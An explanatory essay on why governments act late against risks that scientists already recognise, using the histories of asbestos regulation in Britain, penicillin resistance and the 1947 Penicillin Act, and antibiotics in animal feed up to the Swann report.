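# Why governments respond late to risks that scientists have already recognised

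## How delay is defined and measured

Scientists have often agreed that something was dangerous, and how it caused harm, long before governments acted together against it. Asbestos is a well-documented example, and antibiotic resistance and climate change are larger ones that are still unresolved. Historians, economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied this delay, mostly in separate literatures. Agreement among experts predicts joint action surprisingly poorly. Some recognised dangers led to a treaty within fifteen years, while others went without effective limits for most of a century.

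A claim that a government was late has to specify what it was late for, and people who disagree about lateness are often counting from different starting points. A recognised risk is a danger whose mechanism most specialists accept, even if they still disagree about its size or date. A coordinated response is a set of measures that several governments, or all the main actors within a country, take together and carry out. A binding measure is a law, treaty or rule that obliges someone to act, so a declaration or a national plan does not count.

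A danger is imminent when serious harm has already begun, or when specialists expect it within the lead time, which is the number of years between the decision to act and its effect. Imminence therefore depends on the remedy as well as the danger. A flood expected in ten years is imminent if a town needs fifteen years to build its dyke, but not if it needs three.

Delay can be compared across cases using four dates: the first credible warning, wide agreement among specialists, the first binding measure, and effective control of the harm. A warning is credible if someone in a position to know states on record a specific harm and its cause, and offers some evidence, though not necessarily proof. Agreement is the hardest to date because specialists rarely vote, so the date usually has to come from an official inquiry that later work does not overturn. Control is effective when the measures make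 the harm, or the exposure that causes it, fall and keep falling. Delay between warning and agreement is mostly scientific. Political delay in the strict sense runs from agreement to the first binding measure. Enforcement and lead time add further delay, which is easy to overlook because the law already exists.

### The four dates applied to asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and acid and can be spun into yarn. Breathing its dust scars the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. It also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a normally rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. In *Asbestos*, a 2001 history for the European Environment Agency, Gee and Greenberg trace the earliest account of the hazard to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust injured workers and that its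 particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray described the man to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, and added that factories now reportedly took more care over dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

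Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, thinks historians have overstated the importance of these early reports. In 1899 asbestos took up fewer than six lines of the factory inspectorate's 536-page report, and the leading books on occupational disease passed over it. The industry was small (the 1921 census counted 3,762 workers), the disease developed slowly and resembled tuberculosis, and sick workers left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them. Bartrip finds no compelling evidence and no sustained call for regulation before the late 1920s, and attributes the contrary impression to hindsight.

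He makes the stronger case about when specialists agreed, but he is less persuasive about the warning. Deane had named the material, its physical form and the injury. She had also written that only reliable comparative mortality statistics would prove harm convincingly, and that inspectors lacked the time to gather them. Nobody else gathered them either. When the inspectorate investigated in 1917, it found no further evidence at home or abroad, although the French report was by then eleven years old.

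After a hospital case in Glasgow in 1928, the medical inspector Edward Merewether examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The share rose from zero among those with less than four years in the trade to 66 per cent among those with twenty years or more. He examined only current workers, so he missed people who had already left because of ill health. His report, written with the engineering inspector Charles Price, appeared in 1930, and Britain issued the world's first regulations on asbestos dust in 1931. The delay over asbestosis was therefore thirty-three years if measured from Deane in 1898, but one year if measured from Merewether's report.

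The asbestos rules achieved little. Gee and Greenberg count two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out people who worked with the finished product, often in worse dust. In the United States, Irving Selikoff later examined 392 such workers with at least twenty years of exposure and found asbestosis in 339.

Doctors began reporting lung cancers in asbestos workers in medical journals in the 1930s, and Germany made the disease compensable in 1943. In Britain the decisive study came in 1955, when the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-exposed workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 doctors in South Africa found that all but two of 47 people with mesothelioma had been exposed to asbestos,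 some of them as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

Britain's revised regulations of 1969 set a dust limit that took no account of cancer. Britain introduced licensing and stricter limits in 1984 and, according to Asbestos Law Partnership's *History of Asbestos*, banned imports of blue and brown asbestos in 1985. A ban on every form took effect in 1999, alongside a European Union ban that gave member states until 2005 to comply. By then, annual consumption in Britain had already fallen from about 165,000 tonnes in 1960 to 529 tonnes, according to the British Asbestos Newsletter.

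| Britain | Asbestosis | Asbestos cancers |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1898 (mid-1920s on Bartrip's reading) | 1930s |
| Wide agreement | 1930 | 1955 for lung cancer, 1964 for mesothelioma |
| First binding measure | 1931 | 1984–85; full ban 1999 |
| Effective control | Deaths still far above the level of the late 1970s | Mesothelioma deaths perhaps starting to fall in 2023–24 |

In *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts all asbestos deaths at around 5,000 a year. It counted 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024, compared with an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, and attributes the long rise in these deaths largely to exposure before 1980. Mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after first exposure, so even a perfect ban in 1964 would have taken until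 the early 2000s to show clearly in the death figures. By the definition above, the danger was therefore imminent well before anyone agreed that it existed.

Gee and Greenberg cite one estimate of the harm caused by delay. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 victims. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims in total between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation and the figure is a projection, but a reduction that large is not surprising given the forty-year latency.

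### Candidate explanations

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts against a shared danger while contributing little oneself. It is a natural explanation for delay when each country's restraint mostly protects other countries, but long delays can evidently happen without it. Asbestos dust harms mainly the people near it, so Britain would have kept nearly all the benefit of a ban even if no other country had acted, yet it waited until 1999.

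A second possible explanation is that voters and officials give little weight to harm that arrives after the next election. Düvel and Schmidt (2026) see this as a problem of representation, because lawmakers answer to people who can vote now and not to the people a slow danger will hurt in the distant future.

Organised groups also benefit from the risky activity, namely firms and sometimes their workers, who would immediately lose money from a restriction. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, the year after experts had settled the question of whether asbestos causes mesothelioma. The sick, their families, insurers and the health service paid most of the costs of illness.

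Governments can also postpone strict limits when people expect a device or drug to make them unnecessary. Bartrip sees no reason to doubt that inspectors and manufacturers in 1931 sincerely believed exhaust ventilation would solve the problem of asbestosis in the factories, but says they were mistaken. The trade unions' medical adviser was also enthusiastic about ventilation.

Uncertainty about when harm begins is a less obvious source of delay. Gee and Greenberg describe a "latency lacuna". The disease took decades to appear, and dust levels fell in the meantime, so the available evidence always reflected past conditions. People could always argue that exposure was now much lower and therefore probably safe, as Murray suggested in 1906. Nobody could refute such a claim for another twenty to forty years, by which time conditions had changed again.

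Finally, waiting for evidence may be reasonable. Restrictions have drawbacks, and when a decision is hard to reverse, there is value in postponing it until more is known. The officials who found the evidence insufficient in 1917 were not obviously foolish. But waiting produces knowledge only if someone collects evidence in the meantime, and in Britain hardly anyone followed the health of asbestos workers between 1898 and 1928.

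### What reviews of the question found

Nobody has yet established how much weight each explanation deserves. In *Long-term risk governance*, Shwom and Kopp (2019) reviewed economics, psychology, sociology and political science to find the conditions under which societies act on a long-term risk before a crisis. They judged the subject under-theorised and existing knowledge highly fragmented. There were few empirical tests, and their results were mixed.

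Florian Ulrich Jehn, who summarises the review in Resilience's *Reform or ruin* (2025), reports the familiar finding that a harm feels less pressing the more distant and uncertain it seems. Yet in several studies, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of respondents did not discount future environmental harm at all, and wanted to avoid it equally whether it was five years away or a hundred. Institutions that carry out cost-benefit analysis mostly discount heavily. Jehn cautions that the respondents had nothing at stake, so they may care less about future harm than their answers suggest. Still, short-sightedness may be more a feature of institutions and their procedures than of the public.

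The review also gives a large role to focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw public and political attention to a problem. They seem to work only where experts and journalists already care about the subject and can amplify it. British asbestos policy fits this pattern. An official committee recommended tighter controls in 1979, and the government carried them out after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos plant for a few months. By then, specialists had agreed for eighteen years that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

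*How states deal with long-term destabilizing risks* (Heerma van Voss and Helsloot, 2023) proposes a framework that combines three levels of explanation. Cognitive biases make states poor forecasters, political incentives reward attention to the present, and game theory explains why states struggle to cooperate when each may gain by leaving the effort to others. The paper illustrates the framework with indices of pandemic preparedness from 2019, before COVID-19. Almost all countries had neglected low-cost measures with large expected benefits, although people widely acknowledged the underinvestment at the time. This acknowledgement is good evidence that ignorance does not explain the neglect, but the case is weaker evidence for the framework, because all three levels predict neglect and a single case cannot separate their effects.

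Heerma van Voss's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Thinking fast, governing slow*, studies each level separately. According to Radboud University's *Governments, beware*, professional risk analysts were only slightly less prone than students to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already thinks. Government spending followed a "prevention cycle", in which it rose sharply after a disaster and fell again within a few years, although the risk had not changed. If that pattern is general, a binding measure that depends on yearly budgets may not last long enough to bring the harm under control.

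### The trouble with historical cases

Much of the evidence on delay comes from case histories, which authors usually choose because the warning proved right. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that this was true of every case in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection, including asbestos. Contributors were told to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's news report on the collection, *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That is a sensible way to limit hindsight when judging a decision, but it doesn't correct for selecting cases whose outcomes were already known.

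Hansen and Tickner went on to examine 88 alleged false alarms, meaning warnings that led to precautions and later proved unfounded, and accepted only four. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had objected to that count when it first appeared, arguing that the criteria classed highly uncertain risks as real. The proportion of warnings that deserve belief therefore remains in dispute. In a collection of true warnings, waiting always looks like a mistake, and readers cannot tell how many equally credible warnings proved unfounded. An official reading the inspectors' report for 1899 could not have known which six lines of its 536 pages would matter.

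The literature also covers few dangers that governments dealt with in time, perhaps because a harm that never happened leaves less to write about. Shwom and Kopp propose case studies of those risks as the most promising way to develop a better theory.

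## Penicillin: an early warning and an early law

Britain came close to dealing with penicillin resistance in time. Doctors reported the first resistant infections in 1942, and in 1947 Britain restricted the sale of the drug to the public, almost as soon as its experts had unanimously advised it. Yet by 1959 more than 80 per cent of the staphylococci in some British hospitals were resistant. The reasons must lie in what the law left out and what happened after it was passed.

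### How bacteria become resistant

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them multiplying. Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive these drugs. It is one form of antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which also includes resistance in other microbes, such as fungi and parasites.

Resistance spreads by selection. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and ten of them carry a mutation that protects them from penicillin. The drug kills the other 999,999,990. If the patient's immune system does not kill the ten survivors, and they double every half hour, they will number a billion again after about 27 doublings, or about 13 hours. Nearly all the new bacteria are resistant, so a second course of penicillin does very little. Bacteria in a patient usually multiply more slowly than this, but the order of events is the same.

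In this example the size of the dose hardly matters, because the ten resistant cells survive any dose that kills the rest. It matters more when cells can be partly resistant. A weak dose then leaves alive cells with slight protection, some of their descendants acquire a little more, and eventually even a strong dose fails to kill them.

*Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections and blood poisoning, mostly survived penicillin by making penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys the drug. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) notes that the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain had identified this enzyme in another bacterium in 1940. Penicillin became available as a medicine in the United States only in 1943.

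Bacteria have a second way of acquiring resistance, which nobody understood in the 1940s. One bacterium can copy a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome, into another bacterium, even one of a different species. Plasmids often carry resistance to several drugs, so treatment with any one of those drugs favours resistance to all of them.

The evidence came from dysentery caused by the bacterium *Shigella* in Japan. By 1952 only about 20 per cent of *Shigella* samples there still responded to sulphonamides, an older class of drug, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in the Aquaculture Sector*. From 1957 Japanese laboratories found more and more strains that resisted several drugs. Researchers traced this to bacteria passing resistance to one another, and a review in English by Tsutomu Watanabe made the finding known in the West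 by 1963. Until then, specialists had thought resistance passed only from a cell to its descendants, so they had underestimated how far it could spread.

### The warnings

Other drugs had failed in this way before penicillin. Orsini and colleagues describe how the German bacteriologist Paul Ehrlich saw sleeping sickness parasites become resistant to arsenic compounds in his laboratory between 1907 and 1909. Sulphonamides failed in some gonorrhoea patients in Baltimore in 1937, and by 1944 they were failing in more than 30 per cent. The doctors who reported this wanted the drugs sold only on prescription.

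In 1942 Rammelkamp and Maxon reported in *Resistance of Staphylococcus aureus to the Action of Penicillin* that patients with staphylococcal infections did not always respond to the new drug. They also exposed successive generations of the bacteria to low concentrations of penicillin and found that it took higher and higher doses to kill them.

Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. Fleming (1945), *Penicillin*, is mostly about the mould and its properties, and the warning comes near the end. He said that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory with doses too small to kill them, and that the same thing had "occasionally happened in the body". He then imagined a Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little of it, and infects his wife with the surviving streptococci. She develops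 pneumonia, penicillin fails, and she dies. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough."

The story was set in a future where people could dose themselves. At the time, doctors gave most penicillin by injection in hospitals, and no oral form was on sale until 1951, according to *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), a case study for the research group AI Impacts. In 1944 one physician argued that this inconvenience made resistance less likely than it had been with sulphonamides.

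The bacteriologist Mary Barber saw very few penicillin-resistant staphylococci at Hammersmith Hospital in London before 1944. Between April 1946 and June 1947 the resistant share rose from 12.5 to 38 per cent, and in 1948 she reported 59 per cent. According to the Royal Society of Biology, she was the first to recognise that a small minority of penicillinase-producing cells had multiplied. Her figures came from one hospital, but they fit the wider record. Chambers (2001), in *The Changing Epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus*, estimates that 25 per cent of hospital strains were resistant six years after penicillin's introduction in 1941, and that strains in the community took fifteen to twenty years to reach the same level.

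### The Penicillin Act of 1947

In 1946 an order made under emergency powers left over from the war banned the sale of penicillin in Britain without a prescription because the drug was scarce. By early 1947 factories were making more than the country needed, but the ban remained. According to Hansard (1947), the official record of Parliament, the Conservative MP Sir John Mellor objected in February that people should be free to disregard medical opinion, though he respected it. The government, which already had a Bill in draft, answered that Fleming and other experts thought uncontrolled use dangerous, and that the United States had lifted its own control and then had to reimpose it.

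Aneurin Bevan, the Minister of Health, presented the Bill to the Commons in June. He had consulted Fleming, the ministry's advisers on venereal disease and pathology, and a professor of medicine. He told MPs that all four foresaw "very grave dangers to the public health" if anyone could buy the drug (Hansard, 9 June). Bevan did not want it to become "the plaything of quacks" who would sell penicillin lipstick, rouge and waistbands.

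Bevan had the mechanism partly wrong. He spoke as if the patient became immune to penicillin, when it is the bacteria that become resistant. A careless user therefore endangers everyone who catches his bacteria, which gives a government a much better reason to interfere than if, as Bevan implied, he mainly harmed himself. Other members were more accurate: Hugh Linstead mentioned resistant organisms in British troops under treatment for venereal disease in Italy, and Somerville Hastings explained that microbes pass their resistance on to their descendants.

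Hardly anyone denied that resistance was real, but several MPs thought the Bill went too far. Mellor called it "a novel step" to control a medicine that was neither a poison nor a dangerous drug. Sidney Marshall asked why penicillin needed an Act of Parliament when adrenaline and insulin had not. E. P. Smith accepted the control because of resistance, but disliked giving ministers the power to add drugs not yet discovered (Hansard, 12 June). At the committee stage, Mellor complained that the Bill covered every preparation, so ministers could not release a penicillin cream from control even if it proved harmless (Hansard, 18 June).

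Mellor also proposed that the Act expire at the end of 1952, so that Parliament would have to look at the evidence again. John Edwards, the junior health minister, replied that the dangers had already been demonstrated and that he saw no reason to expect a different view in five or ten years. The Commons rejected the time limit and passed the Bill the same night, according to Hansard. Edwards was right about the science, but a compulsory review in 1952 might have been useful for a reason Mellor did not have in mind, since hospital resistance had kept rising under the Act.

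Several things made the Act easier to pass than most restrictions. It continued an existing control, so the public lost no access it had recently had. Wholesalers, exporters, hospitals and researchers were exempt, and doctors kept their control over the drug. The sellers of penicillin cosmetics lost a market, but they had little support in Parliament. The Act later caused difficulty on merchant ships that carried no doctor, and by 1950 the government needed a short Bill to amend it (Hansard, 1950).

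The United States took a similar step a little later. By 1953 its Food and Drug Administration had made antibiotics prescription-only, and an agency official listed resistant strains among the reasons. Stewart counts both laws as early successes, and they were binding measures against a recognised risk. But they were not coordinated internationally, and neither limited how much a doctor could prescribe.

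### Careless patients or careless doctors

Fleming was worried about people like Mr X, who treats himself and takes too little penicillin. Barber wrote in 1948 about the "widespread and often indiscriminate use of penicillin", particularly to prevent infections that patients did not yet have, for which doctors were mostly responsible.

The Lords had heard a version of Barber's worry in March 1947. In the debate on the *Penicillin Bill* (Hansard, 1947), the Earl of Listowel called underdosing the most serious danger. Lord Strabolgi then read out a letter from E. W. Fish, a colleague of Fleming's. Fish feared that doctors would prescribe penicillin lozenges in large quantities, and that patients who sucked them now and then for chronic complaints would breed resistant streptococci in their mouths. He suggested a limit of about two dozen at a time. Listowel answered that this was the profession's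 responsibility, not a matter for statute. Fleming seems to have agreed, since Fish wrote that Fleming felt, perhaps more strongly than Fish did, that the law should go no further.

The later evidence supports Barber more than Fleming. Resistance rose fastest in hospitals, where professionals gave the drug, and it kept rising after the law stopped people from buying penicillin freely. The Medical Officer of Health for Barking, then in Essex, published laboratory results for 1959 in which 175 of 213 staphylococcal strains from hospital inpatients resisted penicillin (82 per cent), compared with 32 of 68 from outpatients (47 per cent). The outpatient sample is small, and its members were already seeing a doctor, so resistance among healthy people may have been lower still. Hospitals also crowd patients together, and Barber found that nurses quickly became carriers of resistant strains. Some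 of the gap therefore reflects poor hygiene as well as heavy use of the drug.

The experiments of 1942 showed that underdosing can produce resistance, and Stewart regards Fleming's prediction as correct. But Fleming's advice to use enough penicillin doesn't help when the patient did not need the drug. A full course for a viral cold does nothing to the virus, but it favours resistant cells among the body's harmless bacteria, and plasmids can later carry that resistance into dangerous species. Stewart cites an estimate by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that close to half of outpatient antibiotic use in the country is unnecessary or misused. The figure combines needless prescriptions with wrong doses, but it does show that requiring a prescription is a much weaker safeguard than Parliament supposed.

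After becoming a professor at Hammersmith in 1958, Barber tested a stronger measure by having her colleagues follow a strict, agreed policy on which antibiotics to use, according to the MRC Laboratory of Medical Sciences. Stewart seems to place these trials in the 1940s, but Orsini and colleagues date them after the 1958 appointment and call the results extremely effective. The results call for some caution, because Finland (1979), in *Emergence of Antibiotic Resistance in Hospitals, 1935-1975*, found that staphylococci resistant to several drugs became less common after 1960 anyway, as different strains replaced the old ones. Still, a hospital could evidently restrict its own prescribing without waiting for a new law, and few did.

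### Why the effort stalled

Governments were slow to respond to antibiotic resistance mainly because new drugs kept arriving. Streptomycin, chloramphenicol and the tetracyclines followed penicillin within about a decade, and erythromycin came soon after. When staphylococci stopped responding to one drug, a doctor could usually try another. Manufacturers could use resistance to the old drugs as a selling point for the new ones.

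*Hospital Cross-Infection*, a medical article from the end of the 1950s, shows why it seemed reasonable to hope that chemists would overcome resistance. It reports that over 80 per cent of staphylococci from inpatients and nurses were resistant, and criticises unnecessary prescribing. But it calls it an over-simplification to think that more sensible use would solve the problem. The staphylococcal problem "would be solved", it says, if chemists could alter the penicillin molecule so that penicillinase no longer destroyed it. Chemists then produced such a drug, methicillin, which Chambers dates to 1961, and doctors reported resistance to it within a year.

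The new antibiotics removed the pressure to restrict prescribing, much as faith in exhaust ventilation had weakened the asbestos rules of 1931. Unlike the ventilation, the antibiotics did work for a while, and they saved patients whom penicillin could no longer help. But those were also the years when restricting prescriptions would have done the most to keep the drugs effective.

International coordination barely began. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on antibiotic resistance that included Selman Waksman, in whose laboratory streptomycin was discovered, and Maxwell Finland. According to Orsini and colleagues, the participants could not agree on a definition of "resistance", and the WHO did not take on the monitoring of resistance or antibiotic use. Resistance is hard to define because it is a matter of degree, so laboratories that use different cutoff doses or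 tests will get different percentages of resistance from the same bacteria. But the WHO could have begun with a rough common standard and improved it later. Orsini and colleagues suspect that excessive trust in researchers and the drug industry contributed to the outcome.

Hardly anyone was measuring resistance outside hospitals. Stewart found no study of resistant strains in the community before 1957, ten years after the Penicillin Act. Research interest fell in the 1950s, although resistant staphylococci were causing deaths around the world. Governments were also loosening controls on antibiotics in farming, and by 1953 both the United States and Britain had allowed farmers to feed them to healthy animals.

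The discovery of plasmids damaged this confidence but changed policy little. In 1966 *Look* magazine was writing about "superbugs", and doctors warned of a return to medicine before antibiotics. By the late 1960s more than 80 per cent of *S. aureus* infections were resistant to penicillin, both in hospitals and in the community. American reformers spent much of the following decade attacking irrational prescribing, and many general practitioners replied in print that prescribing should be left to those who saw patients.

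### The case as a precedent

AI Impacts became interested in penicillin because it was looking for early, successful efforts against unfamiliar dangers. In *Examples of early action on risks*, the group explains that few past successes seem to resemble current work on the risks of artificial intelligence, and that it matters whether this is because such efforts fail or because people rarely make them. Its benchmark was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

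AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) compared 20 further cases. Rick Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including how novel the danger was and how little feedback people had while they worked on a solution. Years of advance warning carried the most weight, 20 parts out of 44. Antibiotic resistance scored 7.11, the highest of the new cases and just below Szilárd's 7.24. The survey describes the ratings as highly subjective, and the high estimates were on average 80 per cent above the low ones. Korzekwa could not find enough information to score one of the cases.

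The survey also wrongly dates Fleming's warning about penicillin to more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance. The warning came three years after them, and Fleming mentions such cases in the same lecture. The error affects the criterion with the most weight, on which the survey gave 9.6 points for twenty years' warning and 2.75 for none. If the score rests on the wrong date, correcting the date lowers the total from 7.11 to about 4.0, slightly below Hurricane Katrina's. The high score can be justified only if the warning time is measured to when resistance became widespread, rather than to when it first appeared.

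Stewart's longer study examines five features of the case: timing, novelty, scientific concern, complexity of prediction and feedback. It gets the 1942 date right and measures Fleming's lead to a later point, the late 1960s, when Stewart judges that resistance became urgent. This gives Fleming a lead of at least 20 years, though Stewart admits that no clear line exists. He considers the problem very novel, because doctors were not used to a drug that could endanger other people when a patient took too little. That judgement seems too strong given what Ehrlich had seen by 1909 and the failure of the sulphonamides.

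Stewart finds that scientists nearly agreed by the late 1940s that resistance was a concern, with some doubt about its severity. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka made resistant bacteria sensitive again by growing them with sensitive strains, and she thought the gloomier forecasts should be reconsidered. Predicting the problem meant foreseeing several developments, such as the arrival of oral penicillin, but each was fairly easy to foresee for someone who followed the research. Feedback came quickly in the laboratory but slowly in public policy. Stewart concludes that people working on resistance had much better feedback, and more support from other scientists, than people working on AI risk had when he wrote.

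He ends with eight tentative lessons. One is that policymakers can sometimes notice a future danger and pass a new kind of law against it, for which the Penicillin Act is good evidence. The last is that even with broad agreement, serious coordinated effort and research sometimes happen only once the problem is more imminent.

The penicillin record supports that last lesson only weakly. Stewart chose the late 1960s partly because researchers and journalists began to take resistance more seriously then, so the date cannot also explain their change in attitude. Judged by the harm, the danger was imminent by 1947 at the latest, yet research interest fell over the next decade. By the late 1960s, however, the discovery of new antibiotics was slowing. As long as the next drug seemed only a few years away, doctors and officials could believe they had time even when they saw patients dying of resistant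 infections.

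## Antibiotics in animal feed: a known risk and a profitable use

In 1949 Thomas Jukes and E. L. Stokstad, scientists at Lederle Laboratories in the United States, found that small amounts of an antibiotic made farm animals grow faster. According to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*, the research began as a test of waste from drug fermentation as a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed. Chickens grew much faster on the waste because it contained traces of the antibiotic chlortetracycline. A growth promoter is an antibiotic that farmers feed to healthy animals in low doses to make them grow faster. Studies in the 1970s put the extra weight at about 11 per cent for penicillin and 8 to 10 per cent for tetracyclines, according to *Multi-Detection of Veterinary Medicines in Animal Feed for Production*.

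Adding antibiotics to feed exposes whole herds to low doses for months, which favours partly resistant bacteria. In 1951 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let farmers buy medicated feed without a prescription. That year, American bacteriologists reported streptomycin-resistant gut bacteria in turkeys fed the drug.

Britain followed in 1953, when Parliament exempted low doses in pig and poultry feed from the prescription requirement in the Penicillin Act of 1947. Government files examined in *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) show that officials knew about the risk. The Ministry of Health warned that the Act's whole purpose had been to stop indiscriminate use from producing resistant strains. Tom Dugdale, the Minister of Agriculture, privately regarded the change as a medical experiment, and a Conservative colonel asked in the Commons "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin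 to pigs". But experts at the ministerial meetings called the risk to health negligible, and the animal nutritionist Raphael Braude argued that doctors and vets could use other antibiotics if penicillin failed.

Hardly anyone in Britain recorded the effects of putting antibiotics in animal feed. The country lacked laboratories that could measure antibiotics in feed or food, and inspectors checked only the shops that sold the drugs. Sales of medicated feed rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 tons in 1959. By 1963 animals were consuming roughly 44 per cent of the country's antibiotics.

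### Who gained and who paid

A hypothetical example shows why it was hard to stop using antibiotics as growth promoters once farmers had started. Suppose a country has 5,000 pig farms and 50 million people. Growth promoters earn each farm an extra £10,000 a year, or £50 million in total, and the resistance they cause eventually costs the country £150 million a year in longer illnesses and more expensive drugs. The country would be £100 million a year better off without them. But a farmer who stops alone loses £10,000 and reduces the national cost by about £30,000, of which his own share is less than a tenth of a penny. An ordinary resident loses £3 a year, too little to justify a campaign, while every farmer has a reason to pay for a lobbyist.

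The harm from antibiotics in animal feed comes later than the profit, and a patient with a resistant infection can rarely trace it to a particular farm. Patients who misused penicillin also endangered others, but they hoped to be cured and had to get the drug through a doctor, while farmers could buy medicated feed by the ton.

This account fits the later politics better than the original decision. In 1953 the British government, rather than farmers, pushed for growth promoters. It wanted more meat and lower feed imports, and its experts had to persuade a wary National Farmers' Union, which asked for guaranteed minimum concentrations in case the new feeds did not work. Kirchhelle (2020), in *Pyrrhic Progress*, contrasts this top-down introduction with the United States, where the market drove it. The union defended the feeds much more firmly once its members relied on them. *Last Call for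 Replacement of Antimicrobials in Animal Production* credits growth promoters with a significant fall in meat prices, so shoppers shared the gain with farmers, probably without knowing why.

### How good was the evidence of harm?

In 1956 the veterinary bacteriologist Herbert Williams Smith and his colleague W. E. Crabb reported that resistance in gut bacteria was associated with the use of antibiotics in feed. They had struggled to find farms without antibiotics for comparison. Williams Smith then used phage-typing, which identifies a strain of bacteria by the viruses that can infect it, to test whether animals and people carried the same strains. In a study published in 1960, 67 per cent of pigs on tetracycline feed carried tetracycline-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Of 50 people who tended chickens on medicated feed, 30 per cent carried strains resistant to penicillin and 14 per cent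 carried strains resistant to tetracycline. The strains in the attendants and the animals were largely identical.

The government's research councils set up a committee that year under Lord Netherthorpe, a former president of the farmers' union. Braude, who sat on its scientific subcommittee, asked Williams Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone. Williams Smith admitted he had none. In 1962 the committee left the existing feeds alone and even recommended extending them to calves, but it proposed that new antibiotics be used as growth promoters only if they had no medical use.

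Braude's question was fair in 1960. Carrying a resistant strain does not necessarily cause illness, and most specialists still thought bacteria passed resistance only to their descendants. On that theory, resistance would stay near the farm and fade when the farmer stopped using the drug. It was less fair to treat the lack of evidence as reassuring, because the country had little capacity to collect any, as with asbestos before 1928.

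By 1965 this defence was much weaker. E. S. Anderson, who ran the national reference laboratory for gut infections, and Naomi Datta showed that salmonella could pass ampicillin resistance to other bacteria through plasmids. Anderson's laboratory was also tracking a strain of salmonella called type 29. It examined nine samples between November 1961 and April 1962, and none were resistant. In the same months of 1964–65 it examined 800, and 784 were resistant, including 146 of the 151 from people. Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to one calf dealer in Sussex, who sold very young calves with six-week feeding kits containing many of the drugs type 29 resisted.

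This was good evidence that resistant infections reached people from farms, but weaker evidence against growth promoters, because Britain had not yet allowed them for calves. The resistance in these animals must have come from illegal feeding or veterinary prescriptions. Defenders of low-dose feeds therefore still had a reasonable scientific argument, but the evidence did not justify leaving other farm use alone.

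Anderson thought the committee should act before it knew more. Nobody could say whether resistance would die out after farmers stopped using a drug, so delay might make the damage permanent. The government could lift a ban later if the fear proved groundless. Option value, the benefit of postponing a decision that is hard to reverse, therefore supported a ban at least as strongly as it supported waiting, although people usually use it to argue for waiting. In June 1965 the subcommittee asked for more research and reaffirmed the existing rules.

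By the late 1960s, it was no longer in doubt that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. The remaining doubt was about how much harm farms were doing, and it has never disappeared. In 2018, Kirchhelle still called farming's overall contribution to resistance contested.

### The Swann report of 1969

The subcommittee met again in December 1965 and eventually called for a wider review. The ministries of agriculture and health then argued for months about whether it should cover doctors as well as vets. In late 1967 a resistant strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, killed fifteen infants on Teesside, and a BBC programme linked the deaths to antibiotics on farms. Anderson said the strain might have come from either animals or people, but officials concluded that they could delay no longer. The deaths focused attention on the risk, and journalists were receptive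 because Anderson had spent two years explaining transferable resistance to them.

In 1968 the government appointed a new committee under the molecular biologist Michael Swann, and kept Anderson off it. The committee reported in November 1969 that farm antibiotics had harmed human health, and said that a "cry for more research" should not hold up its recommendations. It recommended that farmers stop using penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters and use only drugs with little or no use in medicine for that purpose. The European Economic Community adopted nearly identical rules in late 1970, and the British ban took effect in 1971. If specialists reached agreement in 1969, the political delay before a first binding measure was only about two years.

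The measure achieved much less than its speed suggests. A vet could still prescribe the same penicillin or tetracycline, at a higher dose, to prevent or treat disease, and according to Kirchhelle, vets earned a 50 per cent markup on what they sold. The Swann committee had said it was hard to find "any excuse in logic or theory" for dosing uninfected animals as a precaution, but it proposed no enforceable limit because it did not want to interfere with a vet's freedom to prescribe. *A History of Antibiotic Abuse*, by the Alliance to Save Our Antibiotics, says farms often gave the drugs for prevention at the same doses they had previously used for growth. The Alliance is a campaign group, but Kirchhelle's archival account supports its main point.

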